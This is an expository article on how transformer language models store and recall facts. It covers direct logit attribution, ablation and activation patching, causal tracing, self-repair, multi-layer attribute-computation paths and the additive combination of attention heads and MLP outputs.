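# Distributed, redundant and self-repairing storage of knowledge in transformers

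## What it means for a transformer to store a fact

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Most large language models are decoder-only transformers, in which the computation at each word can use only that word and the words before it. Training on large amounts of text gives such a model a good deal of factual knowledge. Given the words "The Colosseum is in the country of", it continues with "Italy" without consulting any outside source. Any knowledge it has of this fact is in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, rather than in a table of landmarks and countries.

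Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Colosseum, is in the country of, Italy). At the level of behaviour, a model stores this triple if its weights lead it to the object when a prompt supplies the subject and relation. This definition leaves open how many parts of the network take part and what happens to the answer when one of them fails. Both questions matter to people who want to change what a model knows. Knowledge editing aims to change the weights so that the model gives a new object for a chosen fact, such as Spain instead of Italy. Unlearning aims to change a trained model so that it no longer has, or at least no longer shows, chosen knowledge. Both tasks would be easier if each fact were stored in one place, but facts are often spread across several.

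### From prompt to logits

The Colosseum prompt comes from *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023). A model first splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer). The attention layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and copy information from earlier positions to later ones. The MLP layer works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, called neurons, applies a non-linear function to them and projects the result back to the original size.

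Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. They also show that the output of an attention layer is itself a plain sum over its heads. At the last position, the final "of", the vector that leaves the last layer is therefore

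$$z = e + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(m^{l} + \sum_{h} a^{l,h}\Big)$$

where $e$ is the embedding of the last token, $m^l$ the output of the MLP layer in layer $l$, and $a^{l,h}$ the output of attention head $h$ in that layer. The model rescales $z$ and multiplies it by a matrix that holds one direction for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, its logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For the token "Italy",

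$$\text{logit}(\text{Italy}) = \frac{z \cdot u_{\text{Italy}}}{\sigma(z)}$$

where $u_{\text{Italy}}$ is the direction for "Italy" and $\sigma(z)$ measures the overall size of $z$. (Some models also subtract an average at this point, which does not affect the argument.)

### Direct effect and total effect

Because $z$ is the sum of the embedding and every component's output, the logit for "Italy" can be split into one term for each. A component with output $c$ contributes $c \cdot u_{\text{Italy}} / \sigma(z)$. This split is called direct logit attribution. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers usually subtract the mean logit first, or look at the difference between the logits of two tokens, such as "Italy" and "France".

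Direct logit attribution measures a component's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit when all other components stay fixed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) derives this correspondence formally. It requires $\sigma$ to keep its value from the undisturbed run, because otherwise removing one term would rescale all the others.

Holding everything else fixed is a calculation on paper. In a running model, later components take the residual stream as their input, so their outputs change when an earlier component drops out. The total effect is the change in the logit when someone removes a component and lets everything after it respond. Write $D_c$ for the direct effect of component $c$, and $D_j$ and $D'_j$ for the direct effect of a later component $j$ before and after the removal. Leaving aside the change in $\sigma$, the logit then moves by

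$$-D_c + \sum_{j \text{ after } c} (D'_j - D_j)$$

Suppose an attention head adds 4 to the logit for "Italy", but removing the head lowers the logit by only 1.5. The later components must then have raised their joint contribution by 2.5. If the logit fell by 7 instead, their joint contribution must have dropped by 3 because it depended on the head's output. McGrath and colleagues expected the later components' contribution to drop when they removed a component, but frequently found that it rose, which they named the Hydra effect.

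*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, describes a limit of the same algebra. The sum is exact for the run that produced it, but it doesn't guarantee what will happen in a run where someone has altered one of the terms, because the MLP layers and the rescaling steps respond non-linearly. Direct logit attribution therefore accounts correctly for a given run but is a poor way to predict the effect of removing a term.

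Only components that write to the last position can have a direct effect, because only outputs at that position enter the sum for $z$. An MLP layer processing the token "Colosseum" can affect the logit for "Italy" only through an attention head that moves information to the last position. Its direct effect is therefore zero, though its total effect may be very large. This is usually true of the components that look up facts about a subject.

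### Ablation and activation patching

To measure a component's total effect, researchers run the model with that component's output replaced, a procedure called ablation. The result depends on the replacement. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, which has no special meaning for the layers that receive it. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a library of interpretability tools, notes that zero ablation takes a model outside its normal range by construction. Some of the damage may therefore come from the strange input rather than the missing information. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider slightly more principled. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another prompt. This value is realistic but carries information from that prompt, so McGrath and colleagues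 averaged over 15 alternative prompts, and still saw considerable variation between them.

Resample ablation is one use of a broader technique, activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt and saves its internal values, then runs it on a second prompt and overwrites one chosen value with the saved one. With "The Louvre is in the country of" as the source and the Colosseum prompt as the destination, the experimenter looks for patches that move the answer from "Italy" towards "France". The choice of source determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that swapping the landmark traces how the model handles the landmark, while swapping "the country of" for "the city of" traces how it selects one attribute of the Colosseum among several. Patching does not reveal processing that both prompts share. A patch between the Louvre and Colosseum prompts,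 for example, would miss a component that favours country names in general.

Patching can run in either direction. Noising puts values from the corrupted prompt into the clean run, and a drop in performance means that the component was necessary in that run. Denoising puts clean values into the corrupted run, and a recovery means that the component was sufficient to restore the answer. Neither result implies the other. A late component can restore the answer just because its saved output already contains the results of all the earlier components.

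### The localized picture

Early work on where facts are stored pointed to the MLP layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each neuron acts as a small memory with a key and a value. Leaving out constant terms, the output of an MLP layer for an input $x$ is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The key $k_i$ determines how strongly neuron $i$ responds to the input, the non-linear function $f$ turns that match into a coefficient, and the neuron adds the value $v_i$, scaled by that coefficient, to the residual stream. In a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, the team sampled 160 keys and showed human experts the training passages that activated each key most. The experts found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, such as passages about television shows. *Transformer Key-Value Memories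 Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses this key-value reading and starts from the same formula.

The same experiments are evidence against the idea that a fact is one neuron. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, which is hundreds of memories at once. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every memory in it.

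Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, then looked for the layers that matter for a given fact, using a form of denoising that they called causal tracing. It takes three runs. In the clean run the model completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the corrupted run the experimenters add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" drops. In the third run the noise stays, but they restore one internal state to its clean value and see how much of the probability comes back. (They call the drop in the corrupted run the "total effect". That is a different quantity from the total effect defined above, since it comes from damage to the input and not to a component.)

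In GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues proposed the localized factual association hypothesis based on these results. It holds that middle-layer MLPs take in a representation of the subject at its last token and output memorized properties of the subject, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues tested the hypothesis by making rank-one edits to a single MLP layer.

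Meng and colleagues described outputs that accumulate over a range of middle layers, and they conjectured that any one of those layers could store any fact equally well, so their hypothesis was never quite that a fact has one location. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the tracing on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, but corrupted the subject by swapping it for another real one instead of adding noise. The clear peak around layer 16 largely vanished. Across their settings for this task, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with the swap. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that don't occur in ordinary use, but they don't call the original result an illusion, and on some arithmetic tasks the swap gave the sharper peak. The middle MLP layers probably do matter for recall in this model, but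 how concentrated their role is depends a good deal on how one measures it.

### Recall in three steps

A year later, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) gave a fuller account in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied how information travels from the subject to the answer in GPT-2 XL and in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it answered correctly.

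In their account, the model first enriches the subject. The early layers add many kinds of information related to the Colosseum to the vector at the last token of "Colosseum", regardless of which fact the prompt requires. The team measured this by taking the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to the vector and counting how many appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share approached 50% in the upper layers. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position cut this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

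Next the relation, "is in the country of", passes to the last position. The evidence comes from attention knockout, which stops the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions over a band of layers. Blocking the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject in the middle to upper layers lowered it by up to 60%. Blocking the other words had its greatest effect in earlier layers than blocking the subject did.

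In the third step, attention heads in the upper layers extract the attribute. They use the relation to read "Italy" from the enriched subject vector and write it to the last position. For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer produced an update whose top token was the model's final answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the tokens read off the subject's vector, so the heads do more than pass on an already prominent answer. Some of the factual content also seems to be stored in the heads themselves. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights map the subject to the attribute. There were 150 such heads in all.

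Reading vectors as vocabulary tokens is only an approximation, as the team acknowledges, and it is less accurate in the early layers. The roles of MLP and attention layers also vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLP layers play the key role in GPT-type models, while in Alibaba's Qwen models factual associations lie more in the attention layers. But if the three-step account is even roughly right, the fact about the Colosseum involves several MLP layers at one position and several attention heads at another.

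### Two components, three arrangements

We can know that several components help recall a fact without knowing what happens when one of them is lost. Suppose only two components, A and B, affect a model's answer, and the logit for "Italy" is 10 when both work and 0 when neither does.

| Arrangement | Both intact | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed: both needed | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
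| Additive: A gives 6, B gives 4 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Redundant: either suffices | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A fact is distributed if recalling it requires several components together. This happens when the components work in series, for instance when A enriches the subject's representation and B extracts the attribute from A's output. Recall is additive if each component independently promotes the answer and their contributions sum, so that removing one component removes only its own contribution. A fact is redundant if more than one set of components is enough to recall it. In the table, for example, a later component might produce the answer when it receives the signal from either A or B, and receiving both would have no further effect.

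Heimersheim and Nanda discuss the first and last rows as an AND gate and an OR gate. They show that noising one component at a time finds both A and B in the distributed (AND) case but neither in the redundant (OR) case, and that denoising does the reverse. So if an experimenter ablates A and sees no change, A may still help store the fact, because in an OR gate B is enough on its own.

The rows are harder to tell apart in practice than in the table, because the classification depends on what counts as still knowing the fact. If the strongest rival, "France", has a logit of 3, "Italy" remains the top answer in the additive row when either component is removed, and anyone who looks only at the model's answer will call the fact redundant. If the rival's logit is 5, the answer survives the loss of B but not the loss of A. One reason to report logits is that they show the difference between these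 cases, which the answer alone hides.

Redundancy is a property of the intact network, in which A and B both carry the signal in an ordinary run. With self-repair, B contributes little or nothing while A works, and its output changes in response to A's removal. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of such backup components as OR gates too. An OR gate describes the outcome of the ablation in both cases but doesn't distinguish between them, and the difference matters to anyone trying to delete the fact. Denoising can reveal a redundant B in the undamaged model because B's saved output already carries the answer. If B only responds to damage, its saved output contains almost nothing, so noising or denoising B alone won't reveal its role. Detecting it requires removing A and measuring B's direct effect again.

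## One fact needs several layers, and more than one set of layers will do

In the three-step account of recall, the early layers load many facts about a subject into its vector at once, but this leaves open how many of those layers a single fact needs. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) investigated this fact by fact in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. For example, given the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German", they looked for a sequence of layers that is enough to turn the embedding of "Angela Merkel" into something from which the model can produce that answer. They call such a sequence an attribute-computation path, and they call the path minimal if removing any one of its layers loses the answer. One fact can have several minimal paths of different lengths, so a minimal path isn't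 necessarily the shortest possible.

### Lock, isolate and extend

The search uses three operations, and the first two patch activations at the tokens of the entity, here "Angela Merkel".

The lock operation finds the earliest layer at which the path can end. The experimenters take the entity's vectors after some layer $\ell$ and copy them into every later layer, so the entity gets no further processing while the rest of the prompt runs as usual. They start from the embedding and move up until the model answers "German". The layer where this first happens is $\ell_{attr}$, which is layer 9 in the paper's illustration.

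Some of the layers up to 9 may still be superfluous. To isolate a candidate path, the team needs a second prompt whose entity has the same type and number of tokens but a different answer, such as "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". For a path through layers $\alpha_1 < \dots < \alpha_k$, the input at the entity's position is then

$$\text{input to layer } \ell = \begin{cases} \text{Merkel's embedding} & \text{if } \ell = \alpha_1 \\ \text{output of layer } \alpha_{i-1} & \text{if } \ell = \alpha_i,\ i > 1 \\ \text{value from the Gates run} & \text{if } \ell < \alpha_k \text{ is off the path} \end{cases}$$

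Each path layer therefore passes its output straight to the next one. The skipped layers hold Gates values because the final word, "is", can attend to the entity's position at every layer. If a skipped layer still held Merkel's vector, an attention head could read the attribute from it, and the layer would look unnecessary when it wasn't. With Gates values, anything the head reads from a skipped layer favours "English".

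The extend operation builds the path greedily, taking the longest jump that keeps the answer correct at each step. In the illustration, sending Merkel's embedding straight into layer 5 produces "English", and layer 4 is the highest layer that still works, producing "German". The search adds layer 4 to the path, and the longest jump that works from layer 4's output leads to layer 8. The search stops at $\ell_{attr}$, or earlier if locking the entity after the newest path layer already produces the correct answer. Removing a layer from the finished path would require a longer jump that has already failed.

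This gives the primary path. To look for an alternative, the team ran the same search without the limit at $\ell_{attr}$, so the path could end at any depth.

### What the paths look like

The experiments used LLaMA 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. For each model, the team selected 2,000 prompts that have a one-token answer and that the model answers correctly. The prompts came from CounterFact, a dataset Meng and colleagues built for their editing work.

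| Averages over paths | LLaMA, primary | LLaMA, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer of the path | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Path length, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

On average, the entity needs no more processing after roughly the first fifth of LLaMA's layers or the first quarter of Qwen's, though for some facts processing continued until layer 15 or 20. The great majority of paths contain more than one layer, so these facts are distributed in the sense defined earlier. The title's "non-contiguous" describes Qwen better than LLaMA, since 78.6% of Qwen's primary paths skip at least one layer, compared with only 33.1% of LLaMA's. The rest of LLaMA's primary paths include every layer up to their last.

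The second search found a different path from the first for 80.1% of LLaMA's facts and 82.7% of Qwen's. These alternative paths are longer and end in much deeper layers.

When Hochman and colleagues kept only the vector from the end of a primary path, fed it to all later layers and gave the earlier ones Gates values, LLaMA lost the right answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.05%. Later words apparently need to read the entity's vector at intermediate layers of the path too. To check this, the team gave individual path layers Gates values as input but restored their outputs, so that the next path layer received its normal input but later words could not read Merkel's vector at the altered layer. In LLaMA, 50.1% of primary paths and 80.6% of alternative ones had at least one layer where this blocked the answer. In about 15% of all paths, later words needed to read the vector as early as layer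 0, which the team did not expect because the attribute should not yet be available there.

The relation matters less clearly. Broad relations such as an entity's continent sometimes took fewer layers than specific ones such as a company's headquarters, but the ranking changed between the two models and between primary and alternative paths. Each "layer" here also combines attention and MLP, so a path doesn't show which of them does the work. That could well differ between the models, since the smaller LLaMA-3.2-1B, unlike the Qwen models, shows its strongest effects in early MLPs, according to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*

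### An earlier case: which sport an athlete plays

The idea that looking up a fact takes several layers predates this work. In the 2023 series of posts *Fact Finding*, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how the open model Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. They used 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

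The team ablated one part after another and reduced the process to a small circuit. Attention in layers 0 and 1 combines the tokens of the athlete's name at its last token. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn the combined name into a vector from which a linear function can read the sport, and attention heads, mainly one in layer 16, extract it. When the team fed the model only the name and replaced all attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with averages, the linear readout after layer 6 still gave the right sport for 85% of athletes. Including the MLPs up to layer 15 raised this to 94%. The team suspects that the later MLPs mostly amplify an existing signal.

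Five MLP layers could share such a task in parallel, each reading the raw name and adding its own evidence for "basketball". Or they could work in series, with later layers relying on the output of earlier ones. To test this, the team at Google DeepMind cut the connection between one pair of MLP layers at a time. The later layer received the earlier one's average output instead of its actual output, while both could still write to the heads that extract the sport. Performance fell significantly, especially when the cut connection started at layer 2. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the layers work in series. If layer 2 only made a fixed change to its input, such as doubling the part that represents the surname, later layers would be tuned to that change, and cutting the connection would lower performance even if the layers otherwise worked in parallel.

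*Fact Finding* covers one narrow kind of fact in one model, and the circuit it describes applies to athletes in general. The path search gives a separate result for each fact and covers many relations, but it reveals much less about what happens inside a layer. Because the two methods are so different and both find that several early layers are involved, this part of the finding is fairly solid.

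### A layer can be necessary without storing the fact

Hochman and colleagues conclude that the model stores knowledge "in a distributed way across multiple layers", which is more than their experiments show. By their definition, a path layer may extract part of the attribute from its weights, but it may instead store none of the attribute and only prepare the entity's vector so that another layer can extract it, or convert an extracted value into a form that the model can use.

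Under a hypothesis from *Fact Finding* called hash and lookup, a layer could prepare a vector without storing anything. Suppose a neuron adds up the tokens in a name and fires for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. It must then also fire for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, who may not be basketball players at all. Early layers could solve this by scrambling, or hashing, each full name into a vector unlike that of any other name, and later layers could use that vector to look up facts. Even an MLP with random weights should be fairly good at hashing. Removing a hashing layer would therefore destroy recall even though the layer held no knowledge about any athlete.

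The strict version of this hypothesis failed. A linear classifier could identify the sport better than chance before the supposed lookup began, and its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The MLPs also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, which pure hashing would not do. But on a scale where 100% means treating swapped names like Michael Duncan as unrelated to the originals, most of these MLPs scored 60% to 70%, compared with 20% to 40% when Google DeepMind's team shuffled the weights. The early layers probably do some hashing and some lookup, and nobody has cleanly separated the two.

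A layer may also be necessary without adding anything specific to the fact, because later layers depend on whatever it usually adds. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a case of this among neurons in a small study of Qwen3-0.6B. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital over a wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made no difference. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. Those values were nearly constant across the 10 questions, so the model depended on the neurons even though they apparently carried nothing specific to Paris. The isolate operation can't rule this out for layers, because when the entity's vector skips layer 4, it misses everything that layer 4 would have added, including anything it adds for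 every entity.

A layer on a minimal path is also "necessary" only in the sense that it is needed once the experimenters have excluded the other layers. The intact model might not fail without it. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing a single attention or MLP block had no effect on an entity's final representation, except in the first layer. The experiment measured how similar the vectors were, not whether the model still gave the right facts, but the result is consistent with the idea that neighbouring layers can largely compensate for one another.

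To find where a model stores something, researchers have to change its weights. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) copies the weights of one component at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original and measures how much of the internal signal for the new ability transfers with them. For instruction following, it traces that signal to candidate sources in shallow components. Attention heads in the middle layers mainly gather and route the signal, so they can look important in activation patching without being its source. No comparable experiment has yet shown which layers on the Merkel path store "German" and which only process it.

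### Two paths are not two copies

A model may store a fact only once even if it has an alternative path for it. Hochman and colleagues count a path as an alternative if it differs at all from the primary one, and they don't report how often the two have no layer in common. If one path ran through layers 4 and 8 and the other through 4, 11 and 14, layer 4 could hold the only copy. The paths also share everything outside the entity's position. All the attention heads that read from "Angela Merkel" at the final word remain in place in both experiments, and earlier work suggests that some heads store facts in their own weights.

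The team also joined the beginning of a primary path to the end of the alternative path for the same fact. At least one such hybrid worked for 35.4% of prompts in LLaMA and 32.8% in Qwen. These hybrids prove that still more paths exist, as the team concludes. They also show that layers on one path can often finish what layers on the other began, which looks more like flexible access to shared material than like two separate copies.

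Changing the sequence of layers can also work for tasks other than recalling facts. *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) describes a search over ways of skipping, repeating and reordering a trained model's layers, separately for each input. The search found a shorter sequence that also gave the right answer for more than 75% of the inputs the model already answered correctly, and a sequence that corrected the answer for more than 60% of those it had got wrong. A later paper with the same main title, *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026), reports that for 34.0% of the inputs the model initially got wrong, a sequence shorter than the full model gave the right answer. A search that can check many sequences against the right answer will often find one that produces it, even when the model's normal sequence does not.

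This tolerance has limits. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that in Qwen3 8B, the same model that Hochman and colleagues used, accuracy on exam-style questions collapsed when the skipped block included layers on both sides of layer 6, while skipping layers beyond 25 did little harm. Those experiments skip layers for the whole prompt, whereas the path search skips them only for the entity, which is presumably why it can bypass early layers.

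*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect that many different subnetworks, called circuits, can each reproduce a model's behaviour on a task. The number of possible subnetworks grows so fast with a model's size that some with little overlap must produce nearly the same final vector. They also produce the same answer if the right answer leads by a large enough margin. In experiments on Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits that were functionally interchangeable, and attributes them to a search that samples from many equivalent solutions.

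The path search makes it easier to find such equivalents by looking only at the model's top answer, which can make additive recall look redundant. A second experiment by Yavuz illustrates the problem. It used questions with an intermediate step, such as one about *The Lion King* that leads through "Simba" to "Scar". Patching 12 neurons with their values from a question about the first step usually made the model prefer "Simba". Among the cases where this worked, two groups of neurons with no member in common could each flip the answer in 3 of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Yet the neurons' effects were close to additive, and separate groups turned up mostly where the model had only a small preference for the right answer to begin with. (Yavuz chose the cut-off for "small" after seeing some of the results.)

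It is also unclear whether the deeper paths ever operate outside the experiment. An alternative path may send Merkel's raw embedding directly into a middle layer, which never receives such an input in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range, which can happen even when every patched value is natural. If a class of vectors fills a disc of radius $r$, combining one coordinate from a point on its edge with the other coordinate from another edge point can give a vector at distance $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. In small constructed networks, vectors of this kind activated hidden pathways and still produced the behaviour the experimenter had predicted. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) had already described one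 way this can happen, in which a patch carries variation from a direction that doesn't affect the output into a normally dormant direction that does. Neither paper examined attribute-computation paths, but both show that a path can succeed under patching and play no part in ordinary recall.

Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the model uses the deeper layers for this purpose in a normal run or whether the paths are "degenerate remnants of the training process". One of their checks also suggests some caution about where these paths lie. They filled the skipped layers with Merkel's latest vector from the path instead of Gates values. The primary paths hardly changed, with their average length in LLaMA going from 5.91 to 5.88. The alternative paths stayed about as long as before, but their average end moved from layer 13.93 to 17.73 in LLaMA and from 18.06 to 20.87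 in Qwen. The team suspects that the conflicting Gates signal had forced the model to compute the attribute earlier.

In another respect, their figures are probably too low. A greedy search can miss combinations that an exhaustive one would find, and the team tried only two limits on where a path may end, so they regard their result as a lower bound on redundancy. More searching would find more paths, but it wouldn't show how many places in the weights hold the fact. To learn that, someone would have to damage the weights that supply "German" on one path and see whether the other path still produces it.

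## Separate mechanisms that add up to one answer

A path through the layers gives the model an entity vector it can answer from, but the model forms the answer at the last position. Chughtai and colleagues, whose Colosseum prompt we have been using, examined what each attention head and the MLP layers contribute there. They found that several mechanisms raise the logit of the correct answer, and that most of them could not identify it alone.

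The team worked mainly with Pythia-2.8B and wrote 106 prompts by hand, covering ten relations that range from the sport an athlete plays to the main nutrient in a food. Existing datasets didn't suit them, partly because each prompt needed a single right answer, and a prompt like "The Eiffel Tower is in" can continue with "Paris" or "France". They also listed two groups of wrong answers to compare with the right one. The first group holds other facts about the subject, and the second holds answers that would fit other subjects. If a prompt asks which country the Colosseum is in, "Rome" belongs to the first group and "Spain" to the second. The right answer, "Italy", is both a fact about the Colosseum and a country, and tracking the two groups shows which components favour facts about the Colosseum and which favour countries in general.

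### Splitting a head's output by source token

An attention head at the last position can read from many tokens, and its output is a weighted sum over them. Let $\alpha_k$ be the attention that the head pays to position $k$, and $v_k$ the vector it would write if it attended to that position alone. Its contribution to the logit for "Italy" is then

$$\frac{a^{l,h} \cdot u_{\text{Italy}}}{\sigma(z)} = \sum_k \frac{\alpha_k \,(v_k \cdot u_{\text{Italy}})}{\sigma(z)}$$

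Chughtai and colleagues extended direct logit attribution from whole heads to the tokens each head reads from. For each head, they added up the contributions from the subject tokens ("The Colosseum") and, separately, from the relation tokens ("is in the country of"), then averaged each total over all prompts with the same relation. They call a head a subject head if the subject tokens contribute more than ten times as much as the relation tokens, a relation head if the relation tokens contribute more than ten times as much as the subject tokens, and a mixed head otherwise. They acknowledge that these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

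### Three kinds of head, and the MLPs

Subject heads extract facts from the subject's vector, often regardless of the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still significantly raises the model's score for "basketball", which the team calls a misfire. These heads can be quite crude. When the team applied individual heads directly to various subjects' vectors, a head that extracts athletes' sports produced "fight" for the Colosseum, and one that extracts countries produced "Jordan" for Michael Jordan.

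Relation heads read mainly from words like "country of" and raise the scores of many countries at once, largely regardless of the subject. In a test of this, swapping the outputs of the five strongest relation heads between prompts about different athletes did not lower performance on average. The same swap between prompts about different landmarks had only a slight effect.

A mixed head uses both the subject and the relation. When the prompt asks for the country of the Taj Mahal, head 22 in layer 23 adds 0.86 to the logit for "India" from the subject tokens and 0.25 from the relation tokens. It also adds 0.22 to "Pakistan" from the relation tokens, so the relation part of its output hardly separates the two countries.

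The MLP layers at the last position resemble relation heads, since they raise the scores of many countries without favouring the right one. The model's ranking for the Colosseum reflects both kinds of evidence, with "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third.

Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These figures exclude several components that lowered the logit. A mechanism that raises every country's logit by the same amount contributes to "Italy" but does nothing to separate it from "Spain", so the MLPs' share is a poor measure of how much information they hold about the Colosseum.

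### Why the sum works when its parts don't

Any logit is a sum of direct effects, simply because of how the residual stream works. The claim that recall is additive has to mean more than that, and Chughtai and colleagues set three conditions for it:

1. Several components independently make a positive direct contribution to the correct logit.
2. These components have meaningfully different effects on the logits as a whole, which excludes two copies of the same component.
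3. Their contributions reinforce each other on the correct answer, even if it isn't the top answer of any one component.

The team calls this pattern the additive motif. As an example with invented logits, suppose a model has one subject head, one relation head and only three possible output words.

| | Italy | Rome | Spain | Probability of "Italy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head alone | 3 | 3 | 0 | 49% |
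| Relation head alone | 3 | 0 | 3 | 49% |
| Both heads | 6 | 3 | 3 | 91% |
| Subject head alone, at double strength | 6 | 6 | 0 | 50% |

With both heads in place, "Italy" scores well above the other answers. Removing the subject head leaves it tied with "Spain". Removing the relation head leaves it tied with "Rome", and doubling the strength of the subject head doesn't break that tie, because "Rome" rises just as much. The two heads are therefore not interchangeable copies of the fact, and the relation head in this example contains no information about the Colosseum.

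Real models can also have near-duplicate heads. Three of the heads that Chughtai and colleagues classed as subject heads for countries produced "Italy" when applied to the Colosseum's vector. Losing one of these might matter much less than losing all the relation heads. But all three read the same vector, so they would fail together if earlier layers stopped putting the information there.

The paper's toy example is a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the logit for "true" if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant bias of 1.5 works against "true", so the model answers "true" only if the number passes both tests. Someone who ablated each circuit and looked only at the answers would find both necessary and call the process distributed, even though the circuits' contributions are just added together. Additive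 recall can therefore be mistaken for distributed recall as well as for redundancy.

To check that Pythia needs all four mechanisms, the team removed the direct effect of each in turn. They avoided ordinary ablation because later components can compensate for it. For the eight relations they report, every removal increased the loss, which rises as the right answer becomes less probable, by between 11% and 714%. For landmarks and their countries, the original loss of 0.51 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 60% for the right answer. Removing the direct effect of the subject heads lowered this to about 17%, and removing that of the relation heads lowered it to under 2%. The relation heads mattered more even though they have the least information about the landmark, presumably because without them little would make a country more probable than the many other words associated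 with the landmark.

Explanations of why models learn to work this way are speculative. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that several shallow circuits are easier to learn than one deep circuit, and that small errors matter little after softmax as long as the right answer scores well above the alternatives.

### Where simple addition falls short

The evidence comes from a small dataset of short prompts. The team counted an answer as correct if its logit was among the ten highest, though it usually ranked first. Short prompts make attribution by source token more reliable, because in longer text a model may move information from one token to another before a head reads it. The head may then read from a different token than the one the information came from.

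The team found similar types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models, but in the somewhat larger Pythia-6.9B the relation heads often favoured the right answer. For example, head 6 in layer 26 read only from the relation tokens, yet it produced "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the team blocked attention from the relation tokens to the subject, the head favoured the same set of sports for every athlete. Information about the subject had evidently reached the relation tokens first. A "relation head" in this model may therefore carry part of the fact, and the team expects more complications like this in larger models.

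The simple version of the sum also can't handle some facts. Albert Einstein was born in Germany and died in the United States. If a subject head raises both countries and a relation head raises all countries, their sum doesn't determine which of the two is his birthplace. The model has to combine subject and relation before the final sum, for instance by using the relation to influence which facts the heads read from the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads whose attention to the subject depended on the question in an interpretable way, and considered this mechanism relatively unimportant in their data. Their ten relations mostly have different kinds of answer, so the model would rarely have needed it.

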